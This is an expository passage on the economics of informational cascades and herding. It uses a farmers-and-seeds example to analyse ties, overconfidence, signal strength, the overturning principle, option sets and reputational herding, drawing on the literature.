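An exact tie requires the starting odds, the losses from each mistake and the precision of the two signals to balance perfectly, which hardly ever happens outside a model. Lecture notes on the 1992 paper *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades* call its simple example "non-generic", meaning that almost any change to the numbers would remove the tie. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues say they use ties to keep the examples simple, and that slight changes to the parameters would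 eliminate the ties with similar results.

This is a good defence of their main result, that people in a long line end up copying. Suppose Ann's, Bob's and Carol's plots have precisions of 0.66, 0.67 and 0.68. If Ann sows H and Bob's plot shows l, his odds on H are 0.96 and he sows L, so he always follows his own plot. If both sow H, Carol's odds are 3.9, and an l lowers them only to 1.9, so she copies. If the precisions are reversed, so that Ann has 0.68 and Carol 0.66, an l leaves Bob's odds at 1.05 and Carol's at 1.1, and both copy Ann. Cascades appear in both lines, though neither has ties.

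The defence does not settle what Bob's choice reveals, because removing the tie only makes the answer depend on which farmer has the slightly better plot instead of on a tie rule. When the precisions rise along the line, Bob's field reveals his plot completely, and the chance that Carol is in a cascade is 55 per cent. When they fall, his field reveals nothing, and the chance is 100 per cent. These figures are almost the same as those in the top and bottom rows of the table.

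Carol would need thousands of past results from each plot to tell a precision of 0.66 from one of 0.68 with any confidence. Suppose she knows only that Bob's plot is equally likely to be slightly better or slightly worse than Ann's, while Bob knows which it is. When his result contradicts Ann's choice, he then follows her half the time, and for Carol his H has a ratio very close to 1.25. The coin flip is therefore a reasonable assumption for an onlooker who knows only that two people are about equally well informed, even if the second person never flips a coin.

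### Slight overconfidence

Bob may also misjudge his own plot. Suppose both plots have precision 2/3, but Bob believes that his has 0.68. After Ann's H and an l on his plot, he puts the odds of H at 0.94 and sows L. His choice now reveals his signal, and its ratio is still 2 because it depends on the plot's actual precision. If he believes the precision is 0.65, he puts the odds at 1.08 and copies Ann. An error of less than two percentage points therefore determines whether Carol learns Bob's signal or nothing about it. Underestimating Ann's precision would have the same effect as overestimating his own. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 2023 model by Arieli and colleagues in which "condescending" people, who underestimate how precise their peers' signals are, can improve results for the group.

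Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, use this benefit to explain why overconfidence persists although it looks irrational. Their overconfident people, called entrepreneurs, ignore the herd, so their actions reveal their private information to everyone else. Entrepreneurs also make more mistakes and die more often. The proportion of entrepreneurs that is best for the group balances the information they provide against these losses.

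When the two signals cancel, the true odds are even, so Bob is right half the time whichever seed he sows. If overconfidence leads him to follow his own plot, Carol can learn from his choice what the plot showed. Overconfidence can make Carol wrong more often, though. If two farmers who each followed their own plots have sown H and her plot shows l, the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of H. She would sow L only if she believed her plot's precision was above 0.8, and she would then be right one time in three instead of two times in three.

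People later in the line need more overconfidence to follow their own signals against matching choices. The survey gives an example in which the first ten people all overrate their signals so much that each follows only her own, and everyone after them benefits from ten revealed signals. At a precision of 2/3, the tenth person could face nine matching choices, which are worth odds of 512 to 1. To go against them, she would have to believe that her signal was right more than 99.8 per cent of the time. Slight overconfidence can make the second person's choice informative, but it cannot stop the third from copying two matching choices. Peres and colleagues make a similar distinction in Bernardo and Welch's model, where "modest" overconfidence, which still gives predecessors some weight, leaves a lasting chance that everyone settles on the wrong option.

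Bernardo and Welch assume that everyone knows who the entrepreneurs are. In the model by Peres and colleagues, people know only how likely each person is to ignore the others, and that is enough for Carol too. If three farmers in four slightly overrate their plots and the fourth slightly underrates his, Carol is in the same position as if Bob ignored a contrary result from his plot one time in four, and after seeing two H fields she is 75 per cent confident in H. If Bob sows L, she knows both that his plot showed l and that he is one of those who overrate their plots.

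## Signals of differing strength

Test plot results usually vary in strength. A farmer might harvest slightly more from seed H than from seed L, or three times as much, and the bigger gap is stronger evidence. Bob can't tell from Ann's field whether she saw a slight difference or a huge one. He does know how strong his own result is, and he can go against her if it is strong enough. He will hardly ever face an exact tie, so the tie rule stops mattering.

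### Cutoffs

Suppose each plot now gives a reading s from 0 to 1. The likelihood ratio of H rises with s, so high readings favour H and low ones favour L. Each farmer then does best to sow H if her reading is above a certain cutoff and L if it is below.

With even starting odds and equal losses, Ann's cutoff is the reading that favours neither seed. Bob's cutoff also depends on what Ann sowed. If she sowed H, he should sow H even after some readings that favour L by themselves, so his cutoff is lower than hers. The more convincing her choice, the lower his cutoff. If it reaches the bottom of the range, he copies her whatever his reading. Otherwise his choice shows whether his reading was above or below the cutoff.

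This also applies to the farmers in Ban and Koren's model because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues note, a two-valued result and its precision together amount to one signal of varying strength.

### Plots whose strength has no limit

Their survey gives a simple pair of densities. A density shows how common readings are in each part of the range, and the chance of a reading between two points is the area under the density between them. If H is the better seed, the density at a reading s is 2s, so readings near 1 are much more common than readings near 0. If L is better, the density is the mirror image, 2 − 2s. The chance of a reading below a point t is then t² if H is better and 1 − (1 − t)² if L is better.

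The likelihood ratio of a reading s is 2s/(2 − 2s), or s/(1 − s). If a farmer starts from even odds, her belief in H therefore equals her reading, so a reading of 0.7 makes her 70 per cent confident in H. Readings close to 0 or 1 are almost conclusive. Signals like these, which can be arbitrarily strong in both directions, are called unbounded.

Ann sows H if her reading is above 1/2. That happens with probability 3/4 if H is better and 1/4 if L is better, so her choice of H has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the public belief that H is better to 75 per cent.

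Bob then sows H if

3 × s/(1 − s) > 1

which is true when s is above 1/4. His reading falls below 1/4 with probability 1/16 if H is better and 7/16 if L is better. If he sows L, his choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/7. If he sows H, the ratio is (15/16)/(9/16), or 5/3.

Carol's odds were 3 to 1 in favour of H after she saw Ann's field. If Bob sows H too, her odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent. If he sows L, they fall to 3 to 7, which makes L the better choice, with a probability of 70 per cent.

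Out of every 32 occasions on which Ann sows H, Bob's reading favours H on 20, on average. On seven it lies between 1/4 and 1/2, which favours L too weakly to outweigh Ann's choice, so he sows H. On the other five it lies below 1/4 and he sows L. Bob therefore follows Ann on seven of the twelve occasions when his own evidence conflicts with her choice. He still isn't copying her in the strict sense, because a reading below 1/4 would have changed his choice. He is right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if he always copied her or went only by his own plot.

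A reading of exactly 1/4 would leave Bob with a tie, but any single reading has probability zero, so Carol's 83 and 30 per cent are the same whatever he would do in that case.

### Plots whose strength has a ceiling

The survey's other pair of densities is 1/2 + s if H is better and 3/2 − s if L is better. Readings still run from 0 to 1, but the most extreme likelihood ratios are only 3 and 1/3. If a farmer starts from even odds, no reading can raise their belief in H above 75 per cent or lower it below 25. These signals are bounded because they limit beliefs in this way, whatever the scale of the readings.

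Ann again sows H if her reading is above 1/2, but that now happens with probability 5/8 if H is better and 3/8 if L is better. Her choice of H has a likelihood ratio of 5/3 and raises the public belief that H is better to 62.5 per cent. Bob then sows H if 5/3 × (1/2 + s)/(3/2 − s) > 1, which holds when his reading s is above 1/4, the same cutoff as before. His reading falls below 1/4 with probability 5/32 if H is better and 11/32 if L is better. His choosing H has a ratio of 27/21, or 9/7, and his choosing L has a ratio of 5/11.

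The table compares both kinds of plot with the equally strong plots from the earlier sections, assuming Bob follows his own plot in a tie.

| Kind of plot | Belief in H after Ann sows H | After Bob also sows H | After Bob sows L instead | How often Bob sows L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded (2s and 2 − 2s) | 75% | 83% | 30% | 16% |
| Bounded (1/2 + s and 3/2 − s) | 62.5% | 68% | 43% | 23% |
| All of precision 2/3 | 67% | 80% | 50% | 44% |

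Bob goes against Ann's choice more often when signal strength is capped. The cap weakens his contrary signals, but it also makes her choice weaker evidence, so he can outweigh it with a weaker signal.

The cutoff is 1/4 both times for the same reason. If nobody knows which seed is better, every reading from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and a farmer's belief rises steadily with her reading. Ann's H is therefore as strong evidence as a reading of 3/4, the midpoint of the readings that could have led to it. To choose differently, Bob needs a reading below 1/4, which is further from 1/2 in the other direction.

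### Why the second choice always reveals something

The same reasoning works for many other signals. Assume that the starting odds are even and that Ann's and Bob's signals have the same symmetric distribution, meaning that every signal for H has an equally strong and equally common counterpart for L. A farmer whose signal favours neither seed flips a coin.

Starting from even odds, each signal alone would produce some belief in H. Let M be the highest such belief, or the upper limit these beliefs approach if none is highest. By symmetry, M is also the upper limit on the belief in L that a single signal can produce.

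When Ann sows H, an onlooker knows only that she had one of the signals that lead to H. His belief in H should be the average of the beliefs those signals produce, weighted by how often each occurs. This average, A, is lower than M, the belief the strongest signal produces, unless all the signals that lead to H are equally strong.

Bob sows L if his own signal would give him a belief in L above A, because his evidence then outweighs Ann's. The strongest signals for L give him a belief in L at or near M, which is greater than A, so he sows L with some probability. He sows H after any signal that favours H. Every signal that makes him sow L has a likelihood ratio below 1, so his choice of L has one too. His choice therefore always reveals something about his signal.

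If all signals are equally strong, A equals M and a contrary signal leaves Bob at a tie. These ties, discussed in the previous section, are the only case the proof does not settle.

The proof doesn't show how much Bob's choice reveals. Suppose nine farmers in ten have plots of precision 0.66 and the tenth has one of 0.70, and each knows only her own precision. Ann's H is worth the average, 0.664. If Bob's plot contradicts her, he sows L only if his precision is 0.70. Few farmers have that precision, so his H has a likelihood ratio of just 1.04. If the proportions are swapped, the average is 0.696. Bob still goes against Ann only if his precision is 0.70, but nine farmers in ten now have that precision, so his H has a likelihood ratio of 1.97. When strengths vary only slightly, the share of people with better-than-average signals determines how much the second choice reveals, as the tie rule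 did before.

### Where the proof fails

Each assumption matters. For example, Bob may still copy Ann if the starting odds favour her choice. Suppose everyone starts out 65 per cent confident in H and plots have precisions spread evenly from 0.65 to 0.8. If Ann sows H, the odds in its favour rise to 4.9 to 1. The best contrary signal divides them by only 4, so Bob copies her. If the odds had started even, Bob would have gone against Ann whenever he had a contrary signal and a plot of above-average precision. Ban and Koren studied this case with a top precision of 0.8 and a starting belief equal to the lowest precision, and calculated that one choice is enough to start a cascade once the lowest precision reaches about 0.62.

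People may also start with different opinions. In an example from *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (Noguchi, Sato and colleagues, 2026), the first person starts at even odds and has a signal of precision 2/3, while the second gives H one chance in three and has a weak signal, with a ratio of 3/2 or 1/2. As the second person, Bob would sow L whatever his plot showed if he couldn't see Ann's field or saw that she had sown L. If he saw that she had sown H, he would be at even odds and his choice would depend on his plot, so seeing the first choice makes the second more informative.

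The proof also fails if Ann's signals are sufficiently better than Bob's. Suppose her plot is of the unbounded kind and his is of the bounded kind. Her H gives odds of 3 to 1, and his strongest possible reading against it has a ratio of 1/3, so he copies her. If they swapped plots, he would go against her H whenever his reading was below 3/8.

With equally strong signals, the smallest advantage for Ann was enough to make Bob copy her. When strengths vary, a small advantage has only a small effect, because Bob always copies Ann only if her average precision is at least as high as his maximum. If Bob's precision varies evenly from 0.5 to 0.6, Ann's has to vary evenly from 0.5 to at least 0.7 for him to always copy her.

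Symmetry matters because without it the strongest evidence for L may be weaker than the average evidence for H, as with the farmer whose new seed sometimes gave a bumper crop. Herrera and Hörner, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades*, give a test that covers asymmetric signals. It uses the hazard ratio, which is a reading's likelihood ratio divided by the likelihood ratio of getting any higher reading. They show that cascades never start if the hazard ratio keeps rising as the readings rise and a matching condition holds in the other direction. They hold that these conditions are also necessary.

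Ban and Koren dispute the second half. When precisions vary evenly from 0.56 to 0.8, the hazard ratio falls in places, yet no cascade occurs. They seem to be right. If someone whose cutoff is at a given reading chooses H, the public odds of H become 1 divided by the hazard ratio at that reading. The next person copies her whatever their own reading only if the lowest possible reading would still leave those odds at 1 or above. A cascade can therefore start only if the hazard ratio falls all the way back to its value at the bottom of the range.

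If Bob's signals are unbounded, none of these exceptions apply. However large the lean and however good Ann's plot, he could get a reading strong enough to outweigh them, unless her choice settled the matter beyond doubt.

### The overturning principle

After Ann's H and Bob's L, Carol sides with Bob, even though their plots are equally good. This follows from a general result, the overturning principle, which Smith and Sørensen set out in the 2000 version of their article. According to *Learning about informativeness* (2024), a single switch of action is enough to overturn the public belief. If the next person chooses L, an onlooker should consider L at least as likely as H, however many people chose H before.

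Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, give a short proof that after someone chooses L, an onlooker's belief favours L. The onlooker's belief is the average of the beliefs that the chooser might have held when she made the choice, because she had seen everything the onlooker has seen, and her own signal as well. Each of those possible beliefs favoured L, or she would have chosen H, so their average favours L too.

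Smith and Sørensen's analysis shows that one contrary choice can overturn a long run of agreement. With the unbounded plots, the odds of H are 3 to 1 after one H field and rise by 2 with each further one, reaching 17 to 1 after eight. If the ninth farmer sows L, the odds become slightly more than 2 to 1 in favour of L. She sows L only if her reading is below 1/18, and readings that low are, on average, strong enough to more than outweigh the other eight choices. After a run of any length, one contrary choice leaves Carol between 67 and 70 per cent confident in L, not far below the 75 per cent she would have after seeing only one farmer, who sowed L.

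Bob's agreement is much weaker evidence. He agrees with Ann after any reading above 1/4, including many that favour L, so his H multiplies the odds by only 5/3, while his L divides them by 7. If he hadn't seen Ann's choice, his cutoff would have been 1/2, and either choice would have changed the odds by a factor of 3. Seeing her choice therefore makes his agreement less informative and his disagreement more informative. Noguchi and colleagues call the extra information in his disagreement the overturning effect.

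The rises and falls in Carol's belief must balance on average, because before Bob sows, her best estimate of her later belief is her present one. If she expected it to rise, she should already have raised it. Of the 32 occasions on which Ann sows H, Bob agrees on 27, and Carol's belief rises by 8⅓ points each time, or 225 points in total. He disagrees on the other five, and her belief falls by 45 points each time, also 225 in total. The more strongly an onlooker expects agreement, the less she learns from it and the more she learns from disagreement.

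The principle depends on the chooser reasoning correctly from what she and the onlooker both know. Arieli and colleagues show that it still holds if everyone misjudges how good other people's signals are, as long as the onlooker misjudges them in the same way. A better-informed onlooker may not change sides. For example, if Bob wrongly thinks that Ann's plot is worthless, he will sow L after any reading below 1/2. If Carol knows about his mistake, his L exactly cancels Ann's H and leaves Carol at even odds.

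Smith and Sørensen also allow for people who choose the same option whatever the evidence. Suppose one farmer in ten does this, half of them always sowing H and half always L, and the other farmers know it. With unbounded plots, Bob's L after Ann's H still lowers Carol's belief in H to 40 per cent. But if three farmers have sown H and a fourth sows L, her belief in H stays at 60 per cent, because she can now attribute to habit a choice that would otherwise have needed a very strong signal. So even a few stubborn people make a late contrary choice much less convincing, but they have less effect on an early one like Bob's.

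### When the ceiling starts to matter

With even starting odds and identical, symmetric signals, Bob's choice is informative whether or not there is a limit on how strong a signal can be. A limit matters for people later in line, who have more evidence than one person's choice. The table shows how likely the next farmer is to sow L after a run of H fields.

| H fields so far | Unbounded plots | Bounded plots |
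|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Farmers with bounded plots are more willing than those with unbounded plots to go against a short run and less willing to go against a long one. After fifty H fields, the chance that the next farmer goes against the run is about 3 in 10,000 with unbounded plots and less than one in a billion with bounded ones. In the bounded case, the public belief approaches but never reaches 75 per cent, the level at which no reading could outweigh it. Nobody in this line ever strictly copies, but after a few dozen farmers their choices are, in practice, the same as copying.

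Ban and Koren's table shows the same pattern for top precisions from 0.55 to 1. After two identical choices, the chance of a contrary choice is nearly the same at every top precision, but after eight it is 26 times as high at a precision of 1 as at 0.55. Their figures exaggerate this gap because they give both states equal weight even after the run has made one much more likely. If each state is weighted by the public belief, the ratio after eight choices is about four.

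When the starting odds are uneven, a ceiling on signal strength takes effect sooner. Arieli and colleagues show that, when everyone's signals come from the same distribution, what people do next depends only on the public belief, not on how it arose. So if the farmers start out favouring H, Bob is in the same position as someone further along a line that began at even odds, and a ceiling on his signals can make him copy.

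A very long line of farmers is sure to settle on the better seed only if signals have no ceiling. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish signals that are very occasionally almost conclusive from signals that never are. Carol can interpret Bob's field without knowing whether signals have a ceiling, because if one farmer in a million had a conclusive plot, Ann's average and Bob's cutoff would hardly change. She does need to know how much the strength of ordinary signals varies.

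## More than two options

When Bob has only two seeds to choose from, Carol can tell from his field only which side of a cutoff his reading lay on. He sows H whether he is nearly certain it is the better choice or only just persuaded. With more options, he could match his choice more closely to his belief, and Carol could infer his reading from that choice.

### Stating a probability

Suppose a seed merchant asks each farmer in turn, in front of the others, for the probability that H is the better seed. After the harvest he pays each of them one unit minus the square of the error. A farmer who said 0.7 loses 0.09 if H turns out better and 0.49 if L does.

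A farmer who believes in H with probability μ and states x expects to lose

μ(1 − x)² + (1 − μ)x² = (x − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

She can't change the last term, and the squared term before it is zero only if x equals μ. So she does best to state exactly what she believes.

On the unbounded plots, a farmer who starts from even odds has a belief equal to her reading. Ann's reading is 0.7, so she states 70 per cent. Bob's reading is 0.4, which slightly favours L. Combined with Ann's, it gives him odds on H of 7/3 × 2/3, or 14 to 9, so he states 61 per cent. Carol can work out Bob's reading from the two stated beliefs. She converts 61 per cent to odds of 14 to 9 and divides by Ann's 7 to 3, which leaves 2 to 3, and only a reading of 0.4 gives those odds. Her belief is then 61 per cent, the same as if she had seen both plots. If she had seen only that Ann and Bob both planted H, it would have been 83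 per cent.

Most of the difficulties in the earlier sections disappear when people state a probability instead of just choosing a seed. Suppose everyone begins at 3 to 1 in favour of H, and Ann's plot, which has precision 2/3, shows l. She states a 60 per cent chance that H is better, whereas if she only chose a seed, she would sow H whatever her plot showed. If the odds start even and Bob's signal cancels Ann's, he states 50 per cent and needs no tie rule. If he repeats Ann's number exactly, Carol learns that his own reading favoured neither seed.

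She still has to know what he did with Ann's statement. If he ignored it, his 61 per cent means a reading of 0.61, which favours H. She also needs to know his attitude to risk, because farmers who dislike risk do best by stating a number somewhat nearer to 50 per cent than what they believe. Experimenters who pay subjects by this rule to find out their beliefs face the same problem.

People also round. If Bob rounds to the nearest ten and says 60, Carol can place his reading only between 0.34 and 0.44. That is still much more precise than two H fields, which show only that it is above 0.25. Welch (2023), in the lecture slides *IC*, doubts that onlookers notice fine differences at all. He thinks they probably would not notice if one shopper bought 240 grams of herring and the next bought 245.

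### Responsiveness

The merchant's question is so revealing because every change of belief, however small, changes the best answer. Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, calls a decision responsive if any two different beliefs have different best options, and unresponsive otherwise. An onlooker who sees the choice in a responsive decision can infer the belief behind it. If she also knows what the chooser believed before seeing their signal, she can infer how strong that signal was.

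A finite list of options is always unresponsive, because there are more beliefs than options, so some option must be best for a whole range of beliefs. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, says that people cannot fine-tune their actions to their information. Bob's choice can still reveal his signal. If Ann's plot is slightly less precise than the others, which all have precision 0.6, Bob chooses one seed after h and another after l, so two seeds are enough to reveal his signal. His choice reveals nothing only when all the beliefs he could end up with fall in the range of a single option. Ali proves that every unresponsive decision has starting beliefs and signals for which this happens.

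The best-known result on option sets came earlier. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, worked out which sets let a long line of people find the truth when payoffs fall with the square of the error. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, he showed that a line can always settle on a wrong option if the options are separate points, and that it sometimes can if they form several intervals with gaps between them. (He uses "cascade" for any sequence of choices that converges, so his "fully revealing" cascade is one that ends at the right option.)

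A gap in the allowed answers can hide what people privately know, just as a short list of options can. Suppose the merchant accepts any answer except those between 40 and 60 per cent. The farmers begin 55 per cent confident in H, and their plots have a precision of only 0.52. Ann's plot moves her to 57 or 53 per cent. The nearest answer he will accept is 60 in both cases, so she says 60. Bob therefore learns nothing from her answer, and he also says 60 whatever his own plot shows.

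### A scale that stops at 75 per cent

An unbroken range of options can also be unresponsive, even when there are as many possible answers as possible beliefs. Suppose the merchant accepts any answer from 0 to 75 per cent and none above. A farmer who is 75 per cent confident in H says 75, and so does one who is 99 per cent confident. Ali's own example removes the bottom of the scale instead, so everyone whose belief in H is low enough gives the same lowest answer.

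If Ann's plot has precision 0.9 and shows h, she says 75. Bob's plot has precision 0.7. He is 95 per cent confident in H after an h and 79 per cent after an l, so he says 75 either way. If he could use the full scale, he would say 95 or 79, and Carol would know which result he had.

With unbounded plots, only some of the information is lost. If Ann says 75, Bob and Carol know only that her reading was at least 0.75, which on average gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of H. If Bob's reading is below 0.3, he says a number below 75, which reveals his reading exactly. Otherwise he says 75, and Carol learns only that his reading was at least 0.3, which leaves her 93 per cent confident in H.

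Limits of this kind are common. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of drinking at dinner, where the least a guest can drink is nothing. A guest who mildly distrusts the wine and one who is sure it has gone off both leave it alone, so the next guest can't tell how strong their doubts are.

### When only the exact answer pays

In Banerjee's model, each point on a line is an asset a person could invest in. Only one asset pays, and choosing one close to it earns nothing. If Ann has a signal, Bob copies her when he has no signal and otherwise follows his own.

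Let a be the chance that a person has a signal and b the chance that a signal is true. Bob matches Ann's point with probability 1 − a + ab if it is right and 1 − a if it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio of a match is

(1 − a + ab) ÷ (1 − a)

When a = b = 0.5, the ratio is 1.5, as in the section on ties, and Carol's confidence in Ann's point rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If nine people in ten have signals, the ratio is 5.5 and her confidence rises to 85 per cent. If only one in ten does, the ratio is 1.06 and her confidence barely changes, because Bob was almost certainly imitating.

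If Bob picks a different point from Ann's, he reveals that he had a signal and what it was. With b = 0.5, Ann's point and Bob's are then each right with probability 1/3, and both are wrong with probability 1/3. If he picks the same point as Ann, Carol can't be sure whether he had a signal.

Banerjee traces the problem to payoffs. However confident Bob is in his signal, he either stays on Ann's point or jumps to his own, because any point in between is worthless. Suppose instead that the loss were the square of the distance from the right point, again with b = 0.5. If Ann's signal is at 0.8, she hedges by picking 0.65, halfway to the middle of the line. If Bob's signal is at 0.3, he picks 0.53, the average of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, since it is equally likely that her signal is true, that his is, and that neither is. Carol can work back from these choices to both signals. If Bob has no signal, he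 repeats Ann's 0.65, so Carol can also tell when he has none.

Banerjee conjectured that choices would typically reveal signals in this way if payoffs were continuous and there were about as many possible choices as possible signals. He thought this more likely in his own model if people could vary how much they invested, but noted that real choices are often limited to a few amounts. Machines, for example, come in only a few sizes.

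Rewarding near misses is not always enough, however. Huck and Oechssler (1997), in *Informational Cascades with Continuous Action Spaces*, built a counterexample on a circle. Suppose the farmers each dig a well on the shore of a round lake. The best spot could be anywhere on the shore, and a farmer's loss is the square of her distance from it along the shore. Her signal favours either the north shore, which makes up 60 per cent of the whole, or the south shore, which makes up the remaining 40 per cent, and it is right 70 per cent of the time.

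Ann digs at the midpoint of the shore her signal favours. If she digs in the south, Bob digs where she did whichever shore his own signal favours. Even if it favours the north, the best spot is still more likely to be in the south, because a signal for the south is rarer and so stronger evidence. If she digs in the north and his signal favours the south, he goes to the south. So his choice reveals his signal only if she digs in the north. Huck and Oechssler treat opposite signals as cancelling exactly. The starting chances make the south 60 per cent likely in that case, but Bob's choice is the same either way.

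The shore has infinitely many points, but with two possible signals the best place to dig is always one of the two midpoints. Huck and Oechssler point out that if signals distinguished three stretches of shore, people would dig at points other than the midpoints, and their choices would always reveal what they had seen.

### What an extra option does

Adding an option sometimes hides what a choice would have revealed. In an example from the 2021 version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues start with two possible answers, 0 and 100 per cent, and add a third, 50. Ann's plot has precision 0.7 and shows h. If she says 100, she expects to lose 0.3, and if she says 50, she loses 0.25 for certain. She says 50, and would have said the same after an l, so Bob learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and also says 50.

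The table extends the example to longer lists of evenly spaced answers, all at a precision of 0.7.

| Answers allowed (per cent) | Ann's answer after h | Bob's answer after h | Bob's answer after l | What Bob's answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 or 100 (a tie) | Depends on the tie rule |
| 0, 50, 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| 0, 33, 67, 100 | 67 | 100 | 33 or 67 (a tie) | His signal |
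| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 75 | 75 | 50 | His signal |

Revealing a weak signal takes a much finer scale. At a precision of 0.51, Bikhchandani and colleagues found 49 answers no better than three. If 49 answers are evenly spaced, they are about two points apart and include 50 per cent, so a belief of 51 is closer to 50 than to the next answer up. With 50 answers, none is at 50 per cent, so Ann has to say 49 or 51, which reveals her signal.

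Allowing a middle answer can also make Bob's choice more informative. Suppose Ann's plot has precision 0.8 and Bob's has 0.6. If the only answers are 0 and 100, he says 100 after her 100 whatever his plot shows. If 50 is also allowed, he says 50 after an l, which leaves him 73 per cent confident in H, and 100 after an h, which leaves him 86 per cent confident. The middle answer is best for any belief between 25 and 75 per cent. A farmer's answer hides the signal when both results leave the farmer's belief in that range, and reveals it when only one does.

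Welch's slides contain another case where a middle option helps. People estimate a value between 0 and 1, and each gets a signal whose probability of being good equals that value. If the options are 1/3 and 2/3, a good signal followed by a bad one gives an estimate of 1/2, so the second person faces a tie. If the options are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, the first person picks 3/4 after a good signal, because her estimate of 2/3 is closer to 3/4 than to 1/2. The second person then picks 3/4 after a good signal and 1/2 after a bad one.

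New options that are not compromises have a different effect. In *Do More Bad Choices Benefit Social Learning?*, Poojary and Berry study choices where only one of several items is good. Suppose there are three seeds, and each person's plot points to the best one two times in three and to each of the others one time in six. If Ann and Bob each follow their own plot and sow the same seed, Carol is 89 per cent confident in it, against 80 per cent with two seeds, because two misleading plots are less likely to agree when there are more wrong seeds to point to. Poojary and Berry proved that a long line of people is less likely to settle on a bad item when there are two bad items than when there is one.

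With a third seed, a choice can also rule out some signals but not others. If the first three farmers have sown seeds 1, 2 and 1, a fourth whose plot favours seed 3 sows seed 1, because her evidence is too weak to outweigh theirs. The fourth farmer's choice of seed 1 is therefore evidence against seed 2, with a ratio of 2.5, but not against seed 3.

With the same options, people's choices may reveal all or none of their private information, depending on their payoffs. Suppose each farmer can divide her land between seeds H and L in any proportion, and the worse seed yields nothing. Ann's plot has precision 2/3, Bob's has 0.6, and Ann's shows h. If they want the largest expected harvest, each does best to sow the whole field with the seed more likely to be better. Bob is 75 per cent confident in H after an h and 57 per cent after an l, so he sows only H either way, and Carol learns nothing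 about his result, just as if he had only two options. Now suppose that doubling the harvest always adds the same value for them, whatever its size. The best share of land to give to H is then the farmer's belief in it. Ann sows two thirds of her field with H, Bob sows 75 or 57 per cent of his, and Carol can tell from the road which result he had.

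## Reputation, the wish to differ, and waiting

So far, Ann and Bob have wanted only to sow the better seed, and each has sown when their turn came. Many real choosers also care what others think of them, want to stand apart or fit in, or take part in a group decision. Often they can also wait before choosing. Any of these can make Bob's choice reveal more or less of what he privately knows.

### Managers who want to look able

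Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may imitate other managers, even if they have substantial information of their own. Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011) goes through the model step by step, and the same steps apply to the farms.

Suppose Ann and Bob manage farms for absent owners. Half of all managers are able, but nobody, including the managers, knows which half. An able manager's plot has precision 5/6. Any other manager's plot has precision 1/2, so it is uninformative. The average is 2/3, as in the earlier examples, and the starting odds are even. Ann sows first, Bob sees her field and then sows, and the harvests show everyone which seed was better. Employers compare each manager's choice with the outcome and revise their estimate of the chance that the manager is able.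 The managers care only about this estimate, which is their reputation.

The model also assumes that if Ann and Bob are both able, their plots show the same result, whether right or wrong. Otherwise their results are independent. The idea is that able managers all see part of the same truth, so bad luck that misleads one misleads the others too.

Ann follows her own plot. If employers expect her to, her reputation rises to 62.5 per cent when she is right and falls to 25 per cent when she is wrong. After an h on her plot, sowing H gives her an average reputation of 50 per cent, and sowing L would give her 37.5 per cent.

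Now suppose Ann has sown H and Bob's plot shows l. The two results cancel, so each seed is equally likely to be better. The table shows the reputation Bob would end up with if employers expected him to follow his own plot.

| How the choices turn out | Able managers see the same result | All results are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob both right | 65% | 62.5% |
| Ann and Bob both wrong | 43% | 25% |
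| Only Bob right | 56% | 62.5% |
| Only Bob wrong | 11% | 25% |

When able managers see the same result, Bob averages 54 per cent if he sows H with Ann and 33 per cent if he sows L, so he sows H. Two managers who saw different results can't both be able, and if Bob alone was wrong, employers conclude that he is probably the one who isn't able. If both were wrong, they may both be able but unlucky.

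Employers can work this out too, so they learn nothing about Bob when he sows H, and his reputation stays at 50 per cent. He has no reason to switch to L, since employers would take that as a sign that his plot had shown l. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) applies the same reasoning to everyone further down the line, so all of them imitate the first manager. Carol could therefore see a hundred H fields and have evidence from only one plot.

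When Bob wanted only the better seed, he copied Ann at even odds only if she had the better plot or his tie rule favoured her. Here they are equally well informed, and he strictly prefers to copy, even at the owner's expense. Suppose sowing H gains 1 if it is the better seed and loses 1.5 if it isn't, while L always brings in 0. After one h and one l, sowing H loses 0.25 on average. As a manager, Bob sows H after Ann does, whatever his own plot shows. If he owned the farm, he would follow her only if his plot showed h, and Carol would learn his result from his choice.

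Moreno de Barreda points out a weakness in the model. The managers gain nothing from the harvest, so it would be just as consistent for Bob always to do the opposite of Ann. His choice would reveal nothing in that case either.

### Which assumptions the copying needs

Copying does not require able managers' errors to be correlated. Scharfstein and Stein believed it did, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed otherwise in a comment with the same title as their paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In the right-hand column of the table, where results are independent, Bob averages 44 per cent whichever seed he sows when his signal contradicts Ann's. This tie depends on the starting odds being exactly even. If everyone had begun 51 per cent confident in H, he would average 44.1 per cent with H and 43.4 with L, so he would copy Ann.

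The diners in Banerjee's restaurants did the same. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that the wish to look able leads to the same choices as the wish to be right when signals are independent, two-valued and symmetric, and gains and losses are equal. In that case a manager copies Ann, as an owner would, because the evidence favours her choice.

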